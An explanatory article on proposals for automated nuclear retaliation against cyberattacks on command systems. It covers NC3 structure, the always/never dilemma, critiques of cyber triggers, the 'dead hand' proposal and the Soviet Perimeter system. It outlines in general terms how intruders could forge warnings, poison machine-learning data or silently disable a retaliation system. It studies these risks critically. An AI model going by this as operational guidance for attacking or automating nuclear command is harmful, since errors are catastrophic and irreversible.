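# Automated nuclear retaliation to a cyberattack on command systems, and why it is called the worst of both worlds

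## How nuclear command works and what could be automated

Under automated nuclear retaliation, a system orders or releases a nuclear response when preset conditions are met, with no human decision at that moment. The idea dates from the Cold War, but a newer version concerns cyberattack. A nuclear-armed state may fear that, in a crisis, hackers will cut it off from its own weapons or feed it false warnings, and that its leaders will have only minutes to work out what is happening. One proposed answer is to let an algorithm strike back when it detects the intrusion. There is no public record of any state having built such a system. Critics call it the worst of both worlds because they expect it to cause more accidents without dependably strengthening deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of unacceptable punishment.

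Such a cyberattack would target the state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which it detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Public documents describe the American system in the most detail. It has over 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Satellites and radars watch for launches, staff at ground facilities interpret the data, and fixed and mobile command posts connect to silos, bombers and submarines by land line, satellite and radio. The armed services added programmes one by one over decades, without an overall design, and many specialists describe the result as a patchwork.

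### From the sensor to the weapon

If a hostile state fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States from a silo, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain begin to track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight. The American warning system draws on both kinds of sensor before it passes an assessment up the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) calls this "dual phenomenology", meaning that the assessment uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a fault affecting only one kind of sensor should not look like an attack on the other.

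Officers then have to decide what the data mean. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, describes a series of conferences over secure lines during a hypothetical Russian first strike. The early ones are for assessing the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defence and the senior commanders join a missile attack conference to decide on a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of the order. During the Cold War the United States kept the organisation that assessed an attack separate from the one that would carry out the response, partly to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

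The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He may consult military advisers, but they must then transmit and carry out whatever order he gives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council policy and finds that it rests largely on tradition. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. To give the order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis.

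Staff at the Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command (the military command responsible for nuclear operations), turn the president's choice into a short encrypted order called an Emergency Action Message. They send it simultaneously by satellite and by ground and airborne radio, on different frequencies. Aircraft trailing very long antennas also transmit it at low frequencies that penetrate seawater, so that submarines can receive it without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code. A bomber can still turn back after takeoff, but a crew cannot disable an ICBM once they have launched it.

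All of these steps have to happen in very little time. An ICBM can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, and Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. For missiles fired from submarines, which can get much closer to their targets, he gives "only minutes". He does not divide these totals among the steps, and any fixed division would be rather artificial, since it would depend on the launch point, the trajectory and how long the president hesitated. With a land-based missile, detection uses up the first few minutes of flight, and radar confirmation has to wait until the missile comes into view. The conferences, the decision, the message and the crew's checks have to fit into the time that remains. With a submarine-launched missile, the whole sequence has to fit into a fraction of that time, and the leader's time to decide is the easiest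 part to shorten.

### Always, never, and when to fire

Two demands shape each of these steps. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise, whether by accident or through an unauthorised act. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one demand often harm the other. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay on how hacking affects nuclear stability, that weapons ready to fire immediately or automatically are more likely to go off when nobody wants them to. Disconnecting weapons from the command network and locking them, however, makes them more likely to be useless, or already destroyed, when the order comes. The electronic locks on American warheads reflect this trade-off, since their designers deliberately slowed the process to leave room for a last human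 check.

The dilemma is sharpest in the choice of when to retaliate. Under launch on warning, a state fires when its sensors report incoming missiles and before any has landed. This lets it use silo-based missiles and command posts that the attack might destroy, but its leader must act on sensor data alone. A state can instead wait until the first warheads explode or until the whole attack is over. Waiting removes most of the doubt about whether the attack is real, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that it can extend the time for a decision from minutes to days or even weeks. The United States does not disclose which course it would take. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of all three options, and the ambiguity is deliberate, since an attacker who cannot predict the response has less reason to risk a surprise attack.

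A state can safely wait before launching only if it has a second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually rely on missile submarines for this, because they are hard to find. But the means of giving and delivering a launch order must survive too. Submarines are the most survivable part of the American force, but also the hardest for commanders to reach in wartime. If the order never arrives, a submarine may not retaliate even though its missiles are intact, and an enemy who expects this has less to fear. Supporters of automated retaliation see it as a way to solve this problem.

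### What would set the machine off

Much depends on what triggers the retaliation. One possible trigger is a combination of nuclear explosions on the state's own territory and a loss of contact between its forces and its leaders. The Soviet Perimeter system is the standard example. Both conditions are met only after an attack has happened. Nuclear explosions also leave physical traces that are hard to fake, and US GPS satellites already carry detectors for them. A system with this trigger would act in place of leaders who were probably dead, and it would not have to act before the first warhead landed.

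A second kind of trigger is a warning of incoming missiles. The machine would launch on warning without the leader, saving the minutes now spent on conferences and presidential deliberation. But the evidence would be much weaker. Nothing has exploded yet, the leaders are alive and probably reachable, and the case for firing rests entirely on sensors, which have produced false alarms before.

The third trigger, a cyberattack on the command system itself, is the hypothetical one. Even with no missile in the air, the machine would react to signs inside computers and networks, such as corrupted data, a lost link or unauthorised code. Some of those signs could also come from a fault, or from a spy who only wanted to read data. Hays comes close to describing such a device in a list of illustrative risks. His highest category includes launches without human authorisation and AI tools for detecting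 forged signals that have automated retaliation triggers attached. He lists these tools as a danger for planners to avoid and does not suggest that anyone has built them.

American policy leaves room for a human leader to treat a cyberattack as very grave. A 2024 government report on nuclear strategy defined "strategic attack" to include a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with strategic-level effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on Strategic Command. A crippling intrusion into NC3 could plausibly meet that definition. Defence officials have also said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. Both statements signal what the United States hopes to deter, but neither is a threat of automatic retaliation. A president would still have to judge the event and choose the response.

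Automated retaliation also differs from two arrangements that people easily confuse with it. The first is predelegation, in which a leader authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, but those commanders still decide whether to do so. The American airborne command post is a partial example. If the centres on the ground stop working, a general or admiral aboard may direct nuclear operations under classified rules for handing down authority. The second is the British "letter of last resort", which the prime minister writes to the captains of the country's missile submarines with instructions in case all communication fails. Hays notes that there is no public evidence of an American equivalent. Such a letter is closer to an order written in advance than to a grant of discretion, but the captain must still judge whether the time has come to open it.

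Lindsay uses the satirical film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the always/never dilemma. In the film, the Soviets build a doomsday device that will explode automatically if the Americans attack, and the Americans leave an unbalanced air force commander with so much authority that he can start the attack himself. Both sides pursue "always" too far, the Soviets through automation and the Americans through delegation, and the combination violates "never".

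Automated retaliation also differs from decision support, which is software that sorts data, estimates or recommends while a person decides. In practice the difference can be small, since a president with four minutes left and a confident assessment on the screen may do little more than approve it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. The two can still be distinguished by what happens if nobody acts, because automated retaliation goes ahead while a process with decision support stops.

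### What a cyberattack could do

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network to spy, disable systems or alter data. An intrusion into a command system could do harm in three ways. It could block messages, so that orders do not reach the forces or reports do not come back. It could degrade sensors, so that a real attack is detected late, partially or not at all. It could also forge data, including spoofed alerts, which are deliberate false warnings.

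The first two work mainly against "always". An attacker might want them before a nuclear strike, to weaken the reply. Forgery can work against "never", because a false warning may lead a person or a machine to fire at an enemy who has done nothing. An automatic trigger makes forgery more dangerous because it relies only on its inputs. When a human makes the final decision, a hacker who plants false data still has to deceive someone who can check by telephone. Lindsay adds that an intruder could set off an automatic system by making a mistake while inside it.

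It is hard to judge from public evidence how likely any of this is. In 2013 the head of Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a cyber-related attack on nuclear command and on the weapons themselves. Lindsay also cites Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the US military combined electronic warfare and information operations to degrade the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including nuclear ones. Several of his more recent examples come from related fields, such as Israel's reported disabling of Syrian air defences in 2007. He stresses that gaining remote access to NC3, and controlling it without being discovered, is extremely difficult. Almost every such operation needs custom engineering and long preparation by intelligence services, and nuclear-armed states guard these networks more closely than most. The threat is credible enough for planners to take seriously,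 but as far as anyone outside government can tell, no hacker can switch a nuclear arsenal on or off at will.

### Automation today, and the move to digital equipment

Computers have provided what is now called decision support for nuclear warning almost from the start. In the 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. Early missile-warning radars automatically filtered cluttered echoes, and from the 1970s satellites distinguished the heat of rocket plumes from the background.

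It is harder to establish how AI is used today, partly because writers mean different things by the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop with 30 specialists, says that the United States already uses "classic AI", meaning software that follows programmed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. It says the military is probably exploring machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in data. A few months later, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The two statements are compatible if he meant the newer kinds of AI.

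Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, go further and think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They draw on statements by Strategic Command, whose commander called AI central to modernisation, and on the work that OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratory work is weak evidence, because testing a language model on research problems, or checking what it knows about nuclear weapons, is very different from connecting it to the warning chain. Public evidence shows that automation of the sensors is old and extensive. Automation may also be growing in the analysis that reaches commanders, but there is no public sign of it in the American launch decision. Hays likewise finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to place AI at the critical decision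 points of NC3.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic nuclear policy statement, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. In its defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. These policies leave a good deal open. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a particular proposal to add AI to the nuclear command system.

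The equipment used for nuclear command is also changing. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Space Force is preparing successors to both the missile-warning satellites and the hardened communications satellites. The Air Force is replacing the converted Boeing 747s that would serve as flying command centres, and a new aircraft, the E-130J, will take over relaying orders to submarines. In December 2025 the Air Force also announced an industry day for Looking Glass-Next, a separate programme to take over other missions of the present relay aircraft, which can launch ICBMs from the air if ground control fails.

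Many of the older components are analogue, and engineers are only now moving them to digital designs. These should carry data faster, connect systems better and recover from damage more quickly, but they also give intruders new ways in. Hays observes that the old equipment was not exposed to some modern forms of attack, and that the risk is growing where old and new equipment connect. Cortino and Murphy note that the Pentagon increasingly relies on internet-like networks and digital services for communications, and may not have shown that they work under every kind of wartime damage. Congress has responded by requiring a yearly assessment of the system's resilience to cyberattack, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of safeguards against unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use, including use with a cyber-related cause. There is still some time to decide what the new equipment should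 be allowed to do, because the programme is at a fairly early stage and the specialists at the 2025 workshop thought that much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations.

Russia, like the United States, operates a vast network inherited from the Cold War. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, which makes it easier to introduce new technology quickly, according to Saltini and colleagues. India and Pakistan place their command hubs close to their political centres and have less infrastructure overall, which raises the concern that a single failure could do disproportionate harm. A cyberattack that would cause only minor disruption elsewhere might cut either state off from its forces.

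Planners have worried about lost orders for as long as there have been missiles. In 1961 the United States developed a rocket to broadcast launch orders if leaders had no other way to send them, and it has kept airborne command posts for much the same reason. These measures protected against physical attack by adding routes for the orders, so an enemy who destroyed one command post or radio station would still have to destroy the others. Digital systems make that protection less certain, because a flaw in software that several routes share could disable them together. The state might not discover the flaw until a crisis, when its leaders would have minutes to find out whether they were facing a fault, a spy or the start of an attack. A state that fears its launch orders will not get through could build still more routes, delegate authority to commanders, accept the delay, or leave the reply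 to a machine.

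## The case against an automatic response

A command system run by people can fail to retaliate. Its leader may be dead or cut off, may hesitate too long, or may give an order that never reaches the submarines. An automatic system is less likely to fail in that way, but it may retaliate against an attack that has not happened. In principle, the state accepts a higher risk of a mistaken launch in exchange for more certain retaliation. Critics of a cyber trigger doubt that retaliation would be more certain, because an intruder who can reach the system may be able to disable it as well as set it off. The state would then have taken on the extra risk of accidents and still be unable to depend on the system to retaliate, an outcome called "the worst of both worlds".

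Lindsay uses the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which depends on a large complex of computers, to argue that hackers could either disable an automatic response or set it off. Hackers who found a remote connection to those computers could disconnect the sensors that detect an attack, or block the commands that trigger the reply. Nihilistic hackers could also start the war on purpose. Lindsay allows that intruders with great skill and excellent intelligence might set off just enough bombs to doom the enemy and spare themselves.

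Silicon Republic's *Could a cyberattack spark an accidental nuclear war?* describes a less exotic scenario that needs only a computer crash. Sandro Gaycken, the director of a NATO cyber defence project, imagines that Russia has built an updated "dead hand", a system that retaliates once the country's leaders are gone. A virus crashes the computers of a launch mechanism, the dead hand treats the crash as a sign that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government, and it fires. Gaycken offers this as theory, and it works only if the dead hand treats silence from the computers as sufficient proof of an attack.

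### Why an intrusion is a poor trigger

An intrusion into a command system is weak evidence that a nuclear strike is coming. Such operations need long preparation, so an intruder discovered today may not have planned an attack for any particular date. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, observe that it is generally unclear early in an operation whether the intruder is collecting intelligence or preparing an attack. Spies and saboteurs get in by the same methods, as Lindsay explains, and a spy's program may be able to download a destructive one later. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, began as reconnaissance. The motive may even be defensive, since a state might probe its rival's system to check that the rival's deterrent works.

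Intrusions are still dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* warned that American use of cyberattacks for missile defence would almost certainly undermine strategic stability with Russia. A Russian officer who found an American program in his network would have some reason to assume that an attack was coming. But the program would be evidence, at most, that somebody wanted the option of attacking.

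The intruder can also alter the evidence. An attacker can do little about a missile's hot exhaust, but the signs of an intrusion are data on computers that the intruder has already entered. He can erase them or leave behind tools copied from another state. If the trigger relies on machine learning, he can also corrupt the data from which the system learns or feed it inputs designed to make it err, as Hruby and Miller (2021) describe in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Defenders often cannot detect corrupted training data until the system has made a mistake.

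People could catch such mistakes by checking, but checking takes time. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) explains that AI might process early-warning data faster and so give leaders longer to think. But because even a rare error could be catastrophic, people would have to verify the result carefully, which might use up the time saved. An automatic launch avoids this delay by removing the people who check, so an error in the data can lead directly to a launch. Hruby and Miller doubt that a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, since nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter one.

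A nuclear launch is also irreversible, whereas the damage from a cyberattack can often be repaired. Chatham House's *How to Deter Cyberattacks on Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) says that under the legal rules on countermeasures, a state that hits back at hackers should do so proportionately and, as far as possible, reversibly, after notifying the responsible state and giving it time to put things right. States have only begun to agree on how those rules apply in cyberspace, but a nuclear launch minutes after an intrusion would be very hard to reconcile with any version of them. Some respondents to a survey reported in the paper would nonetheless signal that a cyberattack might bring a limited nuclear strike. Chatham House considers this problematic because it extends the role of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks.

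### The trigger as a target

The software meant to protect the deterrent would itself need protection. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, analyse this problem using the trusted computing base, a computer security term for all the mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. A failure in any of these mechanisms can defeat the policy. Avin and Amadae suggest that the policy for nuclear deterrence has three parts: authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response, they must always be able to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. The trusted base therefore includes, at a minimum, every critical system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine any part of this policy.

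An automatic trigger would add to that list the program that recognises an intrusion, the data it reads, the timer and the connection to the launchers. Each would affect both "always" and "never". For example, there is no retaliation if the program misses a real attack, and the weapons launch without anyone's authorisation if it detects an attack that isn't happening.

Security engineers usually protect a critical computer by shrinking its attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can interact with it. They remove functions, limit the kinds of input it accepts, or physically separate it from every network. Avin and Amadae point out that autonomy tends to enlarge the attack surface, because a system that behaves in complex ways needs many functions and many sources of data. The problem is worse for a cyber trigger, because a program that detects intruders must receive data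 from the networks they enter, so engineers cannot disconnect it from those networks.

Machine learning makes the software harder to inspect, because developers can read written rules but cannot examine behaviour learned from data as thoroughly. Researchers had known for years that specially crafted inputs could reliably fool such models, but Avin and Amadae found in 2019 that nobody had a robust fix. Systems that follow written rules fail when they meet a condition for which nobody wrote a rule, which Hruby and Miller call brittle failure. Testing can reduce both problems, but Shanahan notes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, the only setting in which the trigger would matter.

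Attackers can also start with peripheral systems, which especially concern Avin and Amadae. These include relay satellites, the simulators on which planners test strategies, and the networks that carry news to officials. Many also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement, and they often get less security scrutiny because nobody regards them as nuclear. An attacker may make the same mistake and disable what he takes to be a conventional system, while the other side sees an attack on its deterrent. A person might eventually sort out the misunderstanding, but a trigger that counts damage to that system as an attack could not.

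The two researchers also object to the policy of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, whether people or machines carry it out. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review presented such retaliation as a possible response to attacks on command systems. They argue that deterrence has historically not worked well against espionage and covert action, which cyber operations resemble, and that adding a trigger for nuclear use increases the risk of catastrophe through miscalculation or false alarm. A defender may fail to notice a cyberattack, may not recognise it as one, or may blame the wrong state. For the command system itself, their recommendations include "No autonomy; no ML" (machine learning). They admit that it is not always easy to trace a route from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, or to describe how an enemy would stop an authorised one. They argue from the number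 of openings available to a patient, well-funded attacker, and have no worked example of a successful attack.

### One rule, five cases

A hypothetical rule shows how these weaknesses combine. During a crisis, if security software confirms an intrusion into the command system and the system then goes ten minutes without contact from the national leaders, it launches nuclear weapons at a preselected enemy.

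Requiring two conditions is less prudent than it looks, because both concern the same networks. They are not independent in the way that satellites and radars are, so one intruder could satisfy both. This would be a common-mode failure, in which a single fault or compromise makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

The rule works best when the intrusion is the start of a nuclear attack. If an enemy cuts off the leaders and fires ICBMs at the same moment, the rule triggers a launch ten minutes later, before the warheads land. Officers waiting for an order might not have launched by then, and this is the case that supporters of automation have in mind. But missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive before the ten minutes are up. And if the enemy cuts the links an hour before he plans to fire, the rule triggers a launch fifty minutes ahead of him, and the state has started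 a nuclear war against an enemy who might still have changed his mind. People could look at the satellite and radar data, which play no part in the rule, and a commander with predelegated authority could hold back until missiles appeared, though he might wait too long.

A spy who copies files without touching the links meets only the first condition, but his program could cause trouble if it crashed a communications server by mistake. A sensible defence could too. Avin and Amadae list quarantine among the responses to an attack on NC3, and technicians who disconnect an infected network may also cut the leaders' contact with the launch system, which would start the ten minutes. This would be unlikely to mislead human officers, because the technicians could tell them why the line was dead.

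A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could break into one state's system with tools that resemble the other's, then jam its communications. Johnson and Krabill describe a comparable plot in a fictional scenario. Hackers working for one state fabricate a video of a second state's commanders planning a surprise attack and leak it into a third state's intelligence systems. The third state escalates, and the second retaliates. Lindsay is sceptical of such plots because few actors could carry out an effective intrusion into NC3, which narrows the search for a culprit, and because the victim would have to be gullible and impulsive enough to strike before checking. These are good reasons to doubt that the plot would work against a human government, but they are much less reassuring about the invented rule, which fires as soon as its conditions hold. Nobody would ask the accused state for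 an explanation or notice that it had launched nothing.

A technical fault could also trigger a launch without anyone plotting it. In a crisis, defenders search their networks harder than usual, and they may well find some old, inactive malware, which the software would correctly confirm as an intrusion. If a power failure or a bad update cut off the leaders' communications that same afternoon, the rule would trigger a launch. Hruby and Miller cite similar worries about Perimeter from the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggested that it might mistake a meteorite strike for American nuclear explosions, or fire after a terrorist attack had severed communication lines. A human duty officer facing the power failure could send a messenger, try another line or wait twenty minutes, and the delay would not be disastrous because there is no attack.

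In the last case, the intruder disables the rule, either by feeding the system a false signal that the leaders are still in contact, so that the ten minutes never start, or by blocking the launch command. His side then attacks, and the system does not retaliate. He must keep the sabotage secret because the defenders would repair it if they knew, so they enter the crisis believing that their retaliation is guaranteed. Avin and Amadae warn that such false confidence can make a state reckless in its threats. An intruder can also obstruct human commanders by cutting their communications, but people tend to notice when they lose contact, and a submarine captain with sealed instructions does not depend on one program working correctly.

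An automatic rule beats human judgement only when an intrusion is the start of a real nuclear attack, and only if the enemy has not also disabled the rule. Lindsay expects attacks on NC3 to come mainly from other nuclear powers, since they have the intelligence services to prepare such an operation and the weapons to fall back on if it fails. The enemy most likely to begin a nuclear attack with an intrusion is thus also the one most able to disable the rule, while a clumsy spy or a broken cable could still trigger retaliation. Critics consider this the most damaging feature of a cyber trigger, because the trigger is least dependable against the opponent it is meant for.

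### What applies to people as well

Human leaders would face many of these problems too. People can misread an intrusion as easily as software can, and they may have political reasons to fear the worst. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how, without any automation, the United States might wrongly conclude during a war with Russia that its early-warning system was under cyberattack. It might then reason that Moscow was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike, and decide to use nuclear weapons itself. Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts regard their command system's vulnerability to infiltration as highly escalatory, even if the intruder is only spying.

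Leaders may also have little time to check. Johnson and Krabill write that staff at the North American warning centre have less than three minutes to assess the first indications of an attack. Johnson and Krabill think it would be almost impossible to identify an AI-enhanced cyberattack in the time available for a launch decision. An article in War on the Rocks adds that an American president may launch on warning when the sensors indicate a threat with medium or high confidence, even if nobody has proved that the warning is real. People under this pressure sometimes want to give up the decision. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a series of wargames in which players who feared losing command regularly asked to hand it to algorithms.

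A human decision to launch would still depend on software. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) finds that nearly every aspect of managing American nuclear forces, from the stockpile to launch, depends on information technology. An article in Russia in Global Affairs argues that the always/never dilemma leaves any arsenal open to attack from two sides, and that cyber threats build on this old problem without fundamentally changing it. Attackers can also target people. Avin and Amadae describe an influence campaign that makes a rival's officials less willing to answer an ambiguous threat with nuclear weapons, which would weaken the "always" side of the dilemma without an attack on any computer. A missile launched by mistake is equally hard to recall whether a president or a program launched it.

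The remaining argument is narrower but still serious. A person can use information that nobody thought to include in the trigger. He can notice that no missiles are in the air, or doubt a report because it is too convenient. An intruder who has read the rule also knows exactly which conditions to create or prevent, whereas a person's reaction is hard to predict. Lindsay counts hundreds if not thousands of false alarms in the history of nuclear command, none of which led to a launch, and he leaves open whether this was due to good luck or well-run organisations. In either case a person had the chance to hold back, and the invented rule would remove that chance.

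The evidence does not show how often any of the five cases would occur. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that far too much writing on the subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation and considers all of them very unlikely. The critics' argument can still hold, because it compares two designs facing the same threats, however common those threats are. But it does not extend to every use of AI. Lin (2025) grants that scepticism about AI in nuclear weapons systems is "not unfounded" but thinks it covers only a small part of what analysts should be discussing.

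### If the machine waits for explosions

The argument is much weaker against a system that requires nuclear detonations, because a hacker cannot create an explosion by altering data. If the invented rule required several explosions on the state's own territory, the spy, the forger, the broken cable and Gaycken's virus could not trigger it. Perimeter also required explosions, and even then it did not launch by itself. According to Hruby and Miller, it passed authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted the launch codes.

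Speed would also matter less under an arrangement proposed by retired Admiral James Winnefeld, called "decide under attack". While missiles seem to be on their way, the president would decide what should happen if he is killed. Nobody would carry out his decision until several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and a number of hours had passed. That would leave time to investigate a meteorite or a severed cable, and a person would still make the choice to retaliate.

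Some weaknesses remain. The detectors send their readings over networks, so an intruder could try to falsify the reports even though he cannot fake the blast. He could also still disable the system before a real attack, as in the fifth case. A nuclear explosion does not identify the state responsible, so a preselected target might be the wrong one. But the system would no longer launch nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack alone, which was the most frightening possibility. In exchange, the state cannot launch on warning, so it needs a reliable second strike.

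## The case for automatic retaliation

A state that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates must trust that enough of its weapons, and someone authorized to fire them, will survive the first strike. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) doubted that the United States could keep relying on this. They suggested that it might need a system that detects an attack, selects a response and directs the forces without waiting for the president. Their argument rested on the speed of missiles and the risk that an attack would kill the country's leaders. They mentioned cyberattacks only as one of several things, along with bomb blast and electromagnetic pulse, that could disrupt communications in a war. They did not propose launching nuclear weapons in response to an intrusion.

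### Too little time for the president

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut the warning to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expect newer weapons to shorten it again. They quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a ballistic missile and then steer through the atmosphere, so their target can stay unclear until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. An enemy might use these weapons first for what specialists call decapitation, an attack on the command system that leaves the president dead or cut off when the main attack comes.

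The two men considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by moving its ICBMs from silos to roads and railways, but it would then have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it retaliated. It could improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first. They call a first strike antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Or it could station missiles near Russia and China, to leave their leaders equally short of time and push them towards arms control. They believe that similar pressure produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they concede that the plan fails if one power refuses to negotiate.

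Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was automation. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and software would detect the attack, match it to one of those decisions and issue the orders. The proposal is more tentative than its title. They write that AI is "no panacea", that its failures are numerous, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a computer learned the board game Go. They also say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy the country picks.

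Five years later they were less tentative. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a system with two modes. In peacetime, after an election, the new president would work through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president which of his choices best fitted the attack under way, but he would still give the order. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of those choices and authorise the launch. During a crisis he could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so, in the hope of making the enemy more cautious.

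A president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review his options and decide, possibly while aides were moving him to a bunker. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them for this. A choice made calmly over several days may well be better than one made in those minutes, but a president could also get that benefit from rehearsals and manual mode. Automatic mode adds only the ability to fire when he is dead, out of reach or undecided.

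Lowther and McGiffin do not think their system gives AI the authority to decide, since the president has already chosen the responses. But the president has not judged whether a particular attack is real. For that, they rely on several algorithms of different design, which must all agree before an assessment moves forward. If they disagree, a person has to step in. This is a sensible safeguard against a flaw in one program, but it helps less against forged data, because several sound programs can reach the same wrong conclusion from the same false input. A disagreement might also leave the system waiting for somebody who cannot answer, since the automatic mode exists for cases in which no leader is available. The article does not resolve this problem.

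### The published replies

A month after the original article, O'Brien (2019) disputed in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat had grown. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it would give leaders more time, although they would not know where it would land. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, might reach an American port but not an air base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles do threaten Washington, but they also did during the Cold War, and the United States responded by spreading its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. O'Brien thinks Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. He does not deal separately with the hypersonic cruise missile, whose six-minute figure is the most alarming in the proposal, though Lowther and McGiffin described that weapon as still in development.

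O'Brien's other objection applies to cyberattacks as well as missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy would probably attack the satellites and communications links the software depends on, because conventional forces use them too. If the software treats missing data as a sign of nuclear attack, it may fire by mistake. If engineers design it to tolerate such losses, it may also miss the real attack, making it no better than the people it replaced. He adds that Go is a poor comparison because both players can always see where the pieces are.

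Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Lowther and McGiffin later answered that present sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of an ICBM's engines. That is a fair answer for detecting launches, but it is much less useful for judging whether a war has begun. Peter Singer of the New America Foundation told the technology site Motherboard that he liked their call for more reconnaissance but thought some of their other ideas belonged in bad science fiction.

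### How Perimeter works

Advocates can point to one precedent, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) is the fullest account in English for general readers. It draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who served for 30 years in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff and helped build the system.

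Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on during a crisis. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether any communications link to the General Staff's war room still worked. A working link suggested that someone was alive to order retaliation, so the system shut down if no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. If the links were dead, it bypassed the normal chain of command and transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker deep underground.

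The officers in the bunker could order a launch without reaching each missile base by land line. They would fire command missiles from silos hardened against blast and electromagnetic pulse. As these missiles flew over the country, their transmitters would broadcast coded launch orders to whatever weapons had survived. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay in a university history journal, the command missiles would fly about thirty miles up, and the surviving ICBMs would leave their silos half an hour after the attack, even if their crews were dead.

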